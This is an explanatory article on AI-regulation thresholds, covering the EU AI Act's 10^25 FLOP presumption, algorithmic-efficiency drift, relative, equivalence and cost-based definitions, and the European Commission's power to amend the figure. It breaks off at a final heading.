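# Adaptive capability and risk thresholds in AI regulation

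## What a threshold does in AI law and why it goes out of date

A threshold in AI law is a value or description that determines whether a legal duty or limit applies to a model. The best-known thresholds are amounts of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

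The consequences of crossing a threshold vary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares two regimes. Under the American order, companies had to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A limit on releasing the model is a more serious consequence, and even defenders of compute thresholds would base it on test results rather than on the number of operations used in training.

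A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. In American usage, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute. In the EU, the word means a law, such as the AI Act, that applies directly in every member state. Delegation is when a legislature gives an agency the power to make or change binding rules. The agency uses that power through rulemaking, which in US federal law usually includes a published proposal and a period for public comment. Only the legislature can change a numerical threshold written into a statute, unless it has delegated the power to do so.

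### From compute to capability to risk

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is a level of performance at a dangerous task, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, the likelihood of an injury multiplied by its severity. Lawmakers care about harm, which is the hardest of these to measure, so they use easier measures as proxies, with compute standing in for capability and capability for risk.

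Compute is easy to count. An NVIDIA A100, a chip for training AI models, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which Heim and Koessler convert to about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. A cloud provider can check the total afterwards without seeing any trade secrets. The total also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

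*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that more training compute reliably lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Real-world abilities improve less smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may be right, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because success at many dangerous tasks is also all-or-nothing.

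The link between capability and risk is looser. Malicious users can do more damage with a more capable model, and more people will rely on it, so its failures will do more harm. But the harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are and how well institutions cope with attacks, neither of which is a property of the model. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

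### Covering too much and missing too much

Any threshold on a proxy will cover some models that do not warrant scrutiny and miss some that do. Unnecessary scrutiny costs developers money and takes up regulators' attention. When the threshold misses a dangerous model, that model is tested only if its developer chooses to test it.

Public estimates suggest that some models above the European compute threshold are less capable than one that is probably below it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combّines results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 1.60, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model that works through a problem at length before it answers, scores 2.47 at its high setting. Epoch AI, a research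 institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, both above the threshold. It thinks o4-mini probably falls below it. The compute figures are estimates, and the scale measures general ability, which is only loosely related to danger. Still, the capability gap is wide. O4-mini scores at least 0.80 higher than the other two models, while GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5.

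### The arithmetic of drift

A compute threshold that sorted models well when the legislature set it would stop doing so, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data and so need less compute for the same result. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes F operations today will take F/g^t after t years. If F is 10^26, a threefold yearly gain reduces the compute needed to 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. A sixfold yearly gain reduces it to 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, over the same period, which is well under the European threshold.

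A threefold gain is close to several older estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three: a halving of the required compute every eight months (about 2.8 times a year), about 3 times a year, and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give a higher central estimate of sixfold, but the way they reached it shows how uncertain it is.

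The researchers assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data on only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year's improvement in methods raised capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. With statistical error, the range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also assumed that the rate was the same at every scale of training,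 because they lacked the data to test this.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Compute after two years for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Ho and colleagues, low end | 10^26 | never |
| 3× | older estimates | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, alternative measure | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
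| 50× | Ho and colleagues, high end | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate. It tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability. Regulators should arguably watch this quantity, since it shows how soon a follower can match the leader with far less compute. However, the estimate of 60× depends on weights that the analyst assigned by judgment. A legislature that wanted to write a fixed yearly reduction into its statute would have to choose a rate from this range of estimates, and the error from a wrong choice would grow each year.

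### More models above the line

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Developers increased the compute used to train notable models four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the law journal article, so a fixed threshold covers more of the industry every year.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believes are below that level but could be above it. The newest entries date from about spring 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, is missing, so 33 is best treated as a minimum. The count is also inexact because many developers publish too little for a direct calculation. For some language models, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose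 compute is known. Models near the threshold can also require a judgment call, as Inflection-2.5 did. Its developers said they had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and would put the model below the threshold. Epoch put it at 10^25 because it outperforms its predecessor, for which the developers had reported 10^25 FLOP.

Forecasts show the number of models above compute thresholds rising steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 2030 scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. For the lower European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch concluded that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise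 the threshold. Raising it would exclude the efficient models described in the previous section.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Both drifts rest on the assumption that a bigger training run makes a better model, other things being equal. GPT-5, the industry's most prominent release of 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, though the exact numbers are not public. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding.

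Epoch's explanation is based on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of text, and in post-training, developers refine it for particular kinds of work. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old. OpenAI applied the method to a smaller model because a full-size one would have required more time and experiments than it could manage. Epoch expected a return to larger training runs afterwards, so GPT-5 may be an exception to the compute trend. The tenfold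 saving matters more to a regulator because it arrived within about a year, and no steady yearly rate would have allowed for it.

It also complicates the rules for counting compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added around 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch leaves open whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards the total for a small model trained on its output.

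Models also use compute after training, each time they answer a request, which is called inference. A user can get more capability out of the same weights by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. A training threshold does not capture this gain because it counts only the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, the revoked American order and the emerging British regime, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen.

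### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics predicted much of this. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, compares AI firms with banks. American law regulates banks more heavily as they grow, and banks want to grow anyway. AI firms, however, already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it. Ball also argues that if regulators raise the threshold along with the frontier, they will cover only the largest firms, while smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and avoid regulation. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

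Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, objected to using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) relays her argument that data quality, refinement after training and new architectures all raise capability with little or no extra compute, and that risk also depends on what is in the data and where people deploy the model. The primer argues that thresholds work well for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports because the measured quantity bears directly on the harm. Cohere develops language models and has a stake in the outcome, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. The primer cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B against Falcon 180B, but these sizes count parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and training compute also depends on the amount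 of data. It also claims that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds then on the books. That was plausible for the American threshold, but Epoch's estimates put GPT-4 at twice the European limit a year earlier.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is a crude proxy but argue that it still works as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, another 2024 essay, says that compute should determine which models developers must test for dangerous capabilities, and that only the test results can justify a restriction. If testing at one level of compute finds nothing alarming, the regulator raises the threshold. Without such a filter, every new model would need an expensive evaluation that large companies could afford but startups could not. The number of users or a model's demonstrated impact would be a worse filter because nobody can measure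 either until after release. Heim and Koessler take much the same position, and add that a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and therefore less risky, model.

GPT-5 is evidence against that last point. It also weakens the Transformer essay's premise that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Epoch observed in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. The argument from cost still holds, however, because somebody has to decide which models to test, and no critic has offered a measure that is as cheap and available as early. Even Ball would keep reporting duties at the compute frontier. The two camps disagree mainly about how serious the consequences of crossing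 the threshold should be. A wrongly placed threshold does little harm if it leads to a notice and a round of tests, but a great deal if it leads to a ban.

A compute threshold may need to rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler give efficiency gains as a reason to lower it. They would raise it if models above it proved to pose little risk, or if falling costs brought in developers who could not bear the regulatory burden. The appropriate level also depends on the number of malicious actors and on society's ability to withstand attacks. These considerations cannot be reduced to a formula, so someone has to weigh them again as the facts change.

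*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that lawmakers start from the outcome they want and include from the outset a way to update the threshold's value and to revise or replace its metric. A statute that sets only a number is likely to lack a way to change the metric. An agency that can only raise or lower a threshold of 10^25 can cover a model like o4-mini by lowering it, but will then also cover many weaker models.

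## Definitions that adjust without a new decision

A legislature can avoid having to revise a numerical threshold by writing a definition whose scope changes with the industry. American export rules for supercomputers show why a drafter might want to do this. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A self-adjusting definition spares officials these revisions, but its scope can also change without anyone considering whether it should.

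### Relative to the best models

Alongside its compute threshold, the AI Act has a capability definition that adjusts as models improve. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities, which mark a model as having systemic risk, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This capability threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a provider whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. More providers will be able to make that argument as the frontier advances. The Act calls for evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but Article 3(64) does not specify how close a model must come to the most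 advanced ones to count as matching them.

Two definitions from outside the law use a twelve-month period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least a year. Developers can show this with ordinary benchmarks or with tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires performance no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. Its definition also includes systems, meaning models together with the software around them, so it can reflect gains from longer reasoning that a training threshold misses.

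If B(t) is the best score that any model has reached by year t, both definitions put the threshold at about B(t − 1). The gap between the threshold and the frontier is then one year's progress, so many models fall within it when progress is fast. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered. After a long period without progress, the two definitions would give different results, even though the leading models would be as capable as before. The auditing definition would still cover models tied for first place, because they would be less than a year behind. The Forum's definition would cover a single best model at most, and none if several were tied.

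A relative definition can also stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen keeps that ability when a rival releases something better. But it will eventually fall more than a year behind, and any duties that depend on the definition will end whether or not the danger has declined. The danger may have declined by then, because hospitals and suppliers of genetic material have improved their defences or because investigators have learned how people misuse the model.

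Maldonado wants the legal category to stay limited to a relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation. Keeping the category small can conflict with basing it on capabilities, because the number of models able to cause a particular harm grows as other developers catch up. A relative definition keeps the category small by covering only the few leading models, so it suits duties that exist because a model is new, such as a first round of testing, better than duties that exist because a model is dangerous, such as protecting its weights from theft.

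General benchmarks also miss specialised models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area and still score poorly overall. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, where meeting any one would be enough. Executive Order 14110 similarly set a separate compute threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

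### Equivalent to a fixed reference

California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage contained a definition that adjusted in the opposite direction. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks. Because that level of capability was fixed, the definition would have covered models trained with less and less compute as methods improved, and legislators did not have to guess in advance how quickly methods would improve.

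The developer would do the measuring, at least initially. Because the test concerns what someone could reasonably expect, a developer could apply it before training, using scaling laws and results from earlier models. This would give the same early warning as a compute threshold, but with less certainty about who is covered.

The choice of reference made the uncertainty worse. *Legal Considerations* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and Maldonado names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model past 10^26. A developer in 2024 would therefore have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody had released. A drafter could solve this by naming an existing model or listing the scores to match. Somebody would still have to keep the reference model available so that developers could run it on later benchmarks.

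An agency could remove much of the guesswork by publishing the equivalent amount of compute each year, but *Legal Considerations* warns that companies could challenge the figure in court if the statute did not expressly authorise the agency to set it.

The equivalence test will cover more models over time, as small firms and universities reach performance that only the largest companies could reach in 2024. The wider coverage is justified if that level of performance is dangerous, though enforcement will be harder with so many developers. If it turns out to be harmless, the law provides no way to exempt the models that reach it.

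### Cost and revenue floors

After critics argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the equivalence test with a cost floor of $100 million in the final bill. *Legal Considerations* explains that this reversed the direction of adjustment, because the equivalence test was an alternative to the compute threshold and could only add models, while the cost floor was a further condition and could only remove them. The floor would have removed none at first, because a training run of more than 10^26 operations already cost over $100 million, but would have removed more as computing became cheaper.

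Under the final bill, the developer calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. At a price of p dollars per operation, a floor of M dollars corresponds to M/p operations. If the price falls by a factor of h each year, the floor in operations is multiplied by h^t after t years. If better methods also cut the operations needed by a factor of g each year, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of (gh)^t. With g = 3 and, for illustration, h = 1.5, a capability that costs $200 million today would cost about $10 million in two years. A cost floor therefore misses dangerous models sooner than a fixed compute threshold does. Inflation lowers the real value of the floor, but much too slowly to offset the falling cost of training.

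A revenue floor measures the developer's size. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million compute-cost floor, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language, according to Maldonado. Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts, and it is a fair guide to whether the company can afford to comply but a poor guide to danger. As the industry grows, more companies will cross a fixed dollar amount, while a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a leading model and stay below it.

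Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Moving spending from pre-training to post-training, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, would not exempt a company. Brundage and colleagues argue for looking at the whole company because harm can also come from weak security, poor governance, or a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

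But a company-based rule can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, can give a newcomer much of the larger model's capability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original text covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision as well.

### Five models under three definitions

To see how differently these definitions behave, suppose that a model trained this year with 10^26 operations scores 100 on a general test of capability. The best model scored 90 last year and 110 this year, and the top score keeps rising by 20 points a year. Each year, methods improve threefold and computing prices fall by a factor of 1.5, as in the calculation above.

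The relative definition covers any model that scores at least as high as the best model from a year earlier, so its threshold is 90 now and 130 in two years. The equivalence test covers any model that scores at least 100. The cost floor covers any model that cost more than $100 million to train, at the prices of the time.

| Model | Trained | Operations | Cost | Score | Relative | Equivalence | Cost floor |
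|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | this year | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | 110 | now only | now and later | now and later |
| B | this year | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | 95 | now only | never | never |
| C | last year | 8 × 10^25 | $120 million | 85 | never | never | now and later |
| D | in two years | 4 × 10^26 | $180 million | 150 | later | later | later |
| E | in two years | 2.2 × 10^25 | $10 million | 110 | never | later | never |

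Suppose a model becomes seriously useful to someone making a biological weapon at a score of 105. Models A, D and E are then dangerous. The relative definition covers A now but stops covering it within two years, although A has not changed, and it never covers E, which is just as capable. The cost floor keeps both A and C covered, although C is harmless, and it does not cover E because E cost too little to train. Only the equivalence test covers all three dangerous models and no others.

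That success depends on the score at which models become dangerous. If that score were 140, only D would be dangerous. In two years the relative definition would cover only D, while the equivalence test would still cover A and E.

### Familiarity

A definition can also depend on how well regulators understand a model. *Legal Considerations* discusses a version in which a model would count as frontier while its capabilities and risks were unfamiliar, and would leave the category once regulators knew enough about them. The paper's precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on the list is legally new, and the agency must review it before a manufacturer can make it.

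A familiarity test fits one of the main reasons for regulating frontier models separately, which is that developers cannot fully predict what the models will do and may not know even after training. The 10^26 threshold was partly a proxy for unfamiliarity. The largest training runs of the time used about half as much compute, so a model above the threshold would have used more than any model developers had experience with. A familiarity test would cover new kinds of models as they appeared and stop covering old ones as knowledge of them improved.

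It is hard to decide when a model is familiar enough. The law could use a proxy such as compute, but that would bring back the problem of drift. It could instead let a regulator classify each model, but then the definition would no longer adjust without a new decision. Familiar things can also be dangerous, as some chemicals on the agency's list are. If testers proved that a model could help build a weapon, the model would be well understood and could leave the category for that reason. A familiarity test therefore needs a separate rule for known dangers.

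### A peg to open-weight models

The last form ties the threshold to the models anyone can already download. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers have published their weights, and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, observes that this allowed the threshold to rise as developers published stronger models.

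An export licence achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally good model for free. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the controls to cover only the most serious risks from the most advanced models. Exporters could ask BIS to classify their models or do it themselves, relying on BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

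The peg still relied on compute as a proxy for capability. Another law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, describes the exempt closed models as "less powerful" than the best open-weight ones, which is a different test from a count of operations. If a developer published a very large but badly trained model, closed models more capable than it could become exempt. A foreign developer could also loosen an American security control by publishing a large enough model. The threshold would be hard to lower again, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

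The peg was never tested in practice. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the first compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

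### The Delaney Clause

A self-adjusting rule can go wrong when it leaves no room for judgment, as happened in American food law. In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause set no numerical limit, so its reach depended on what scientists could detect. As their methods improved, they found carcinogens in ever smaller traces, and the ban became stricter without a vote in Congress.

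Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to allow it. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) concerned a parallel clause for colour additives. The Food and Drug Administration had approved a dye, Orange No. 17, although it caused cancer in animals, because the agency estimated the risk to people at one in 19 billion at worst. A federal appeals court held that the clause allowed no exception, however small the risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court ruled the same way on pesticide residues in processed food, which the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed because it considered the danger negligible.

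Congress replaced the ban for pesticide residues in 1996, 38 years after enacting it. The new standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, lets the agency consider how large a risk is. An AI statute that covered any model able to give some help with a biological weapon could tighten in the same way, because testers with better methods would find traces of such help in weaker and weaker models. An agency could exempt trivial cases only if the legislature had given it that power.

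## The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. This does not require a new statute from the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Commission can also reclassify individual models that the threshold misclassifies.

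### How a model enters the category

Article 51, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, a standard the Act ties to the most advanced models. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The figure of 10^25 appears only in paragraph 2, which presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities.

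The legal condition is therefore capability, and compute is evidence that a model meets it. A model that matches the leading models with less compute still meets paragraph 1(a), although its provider cannot tell this from the compute figure.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider failed to report, it can still designate that model as having systemic risk.

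The argument in Article 52(2) concerns a model's risk, so it differs from the claim that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A provider could also use it for a model that is as capable as the best but for some reason harmless. Of the two arguments, only the one in Article 52(2) has an explicit procedure.

The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model under paragraph 1(b). Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy) and the types of input and output. The criteria also include autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission thinks could be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The measures of size have the same weakness as the compute threshold, because a small model distilled from a large one would score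 low on all of them. To designate such a model, the Commission would have to rely on what it can do or how many people use it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's systemic-risk designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 has no matching procedure for models classified through the compute presumption, although they will eventually fall behind the frontier.

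### What the presumption makes possible

With a fixed cut-off, the legislature has to accept every misclassification. A rebuttable presumption only determines who has the burden of proof. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to show why it does not belong in the category, while the Commission has to show why a model below that threshold does. The threshold can be rough because either side can correct an error about one model without changing the threshold for all the others.

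Under Recital 111 in the AI Act's preamble, thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk, and the Commission can supplement them by designating individual models. It could designate a model such as o4-mini, which is more capable than Claude 3 Opus but probably below the threshold. The provider of an ageing model such as Claude 3 Opus could argue that the model no longer matches the most capable ones.

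The arrangement works well as long as unusual models are rare, because each correction takes expert time. The provider has to substantiate its case, and the Commission has to examine it. The word "exceptionally" also suits a few unusual models better than a large group of ordinary ones. If dozens of ordinary models cross 10^25, the Commission would do better to move the threshold than to treat each one as an exception.

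### The wording of Article 51(3)

The provision on the AI Act's thresholds begins with a duty, under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them. The provision on Annex XIII is weaker. Under it, the Commission "is empowered" to update the criteria but may choose never to do so.

The duty applies only "when necessary", and Article 51(3) sets no date for a review and names no event that would make one necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may decide when to adopt delegated acts if the basic law sets no date. Legislators could have set a deadline, as they did for AI in machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and two related regulations, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on safety requirements for such AI,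 and those acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Without a comparable date in Article 51(3), it is hard to say when the Commission would be in breach.

The Commission may amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". The reference to paragraph 1 is puzzling because that paragraph contains only the standard of high-impact capabilities, while the number is in paragraph 2. It may allow the Commission to express that standard in figures. The Commission may also "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it can add a capability test alongside the compute threshold. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether.

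The amended thresholds must "reflect the state of the art" in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. This wording can support either raising or lowering the threshold. If the law aims at a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

The Act's category is relative, however. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, capability is k log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. If the leading model has compute F* and methods b*, another model matches it when

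k log F + b ≥ k log F* + b*.

If both developers use equally good methods, b and b* cancel, and the condition becomes F ≥ F*. Shared improvements in algorithms then make no difference, and the threshold should follow the compute used to train the leading models. Epoch AI observed that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, which puts them below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On that evidence, a threshold tied to the leading models would rise, but in most cases by less than a factor of ten.

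The reference to algorithmic improvements fits the first reading, and the phrase "state of the art" fits the second. The Commission could probably defend either, as long as it explained which one it had chosen.

### Limits from the Treaty

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the legislature to delegate only non-essential elements of a law. The legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The EU's Court of Justice treats provisions as essential if they require political choices that belong to the legislature.

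A moderate change to the 10^25 threshold should pass this test, because Parliament and the Council identified the figure in the statute and stated the purpose of changing it. The Commission could not use the same power to rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) or the duties of providers in Article 55, because neither article is on the list of delegated powers in Article 97.

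An extreme change would be harder to classify. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^28 floating-point operations, the presumption would cover hardly any model for years. An opponent could argue that this change, though presented as an update to a number, abolished part of the statute. Article 51(3) sets no upper or lower limit on the threshold that would resolve the dispute.

### The procedure and how long it takes

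Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts the member states have chosen. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, it notifies Parliament and the Council, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

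Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to the Commission's delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which requires broad support among the member states. Either institution can block the act, but neither can amend it. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect, so the Commission does not need majority support in either institution to change it.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation at any time. Delegated acts already in force would remain valid, including any that had changed the threshold. The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the period ends, or around November 2028, but Article 97 does not require the report to cover whether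 10^25 is still an appropriate threshold.

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced these paragraphs of Article 97 but did not change the terms for the compute threshold. The five-year period and starting date are the same as in an unofficial copy of the original *Article 97*. The changes add two unrelated powers to the list. Legislators also left Article 51 unchanged, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the figure of 10^25.

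Apart from the objection period, the durations in this table are estimates:

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, draft, consultation | 2 months | 6 months |
| Internal approval, translation, adoption | 1 month | 2 months |
| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Total | 6 to 7 months | 15 months |

Early clearance by Parliament and the Council could save perhaps two months. Six months is quick for European law, but AI developers also improve their methods in that time. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months and about 4 in fifteen. If they improve sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and 9 in fifteen. The Commission would have to predict the right threshold for when the amendment takes effect, or accept that the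 new threshold will already be somewhat out of date by then.

The Commission can change guidelines faster because they are not binding and do not go through Article 97. In 2025, it consulted on a working paper that suggested about 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares that paper with the final guidelines of 18 July 2025, where the figure is ten times higher, at 10^23. The Commission could make that change within one consultation because the figure was only its own interpretation of the Act. The law firm expects the guidelines to evolve with the technology.

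### Calls for a new figure

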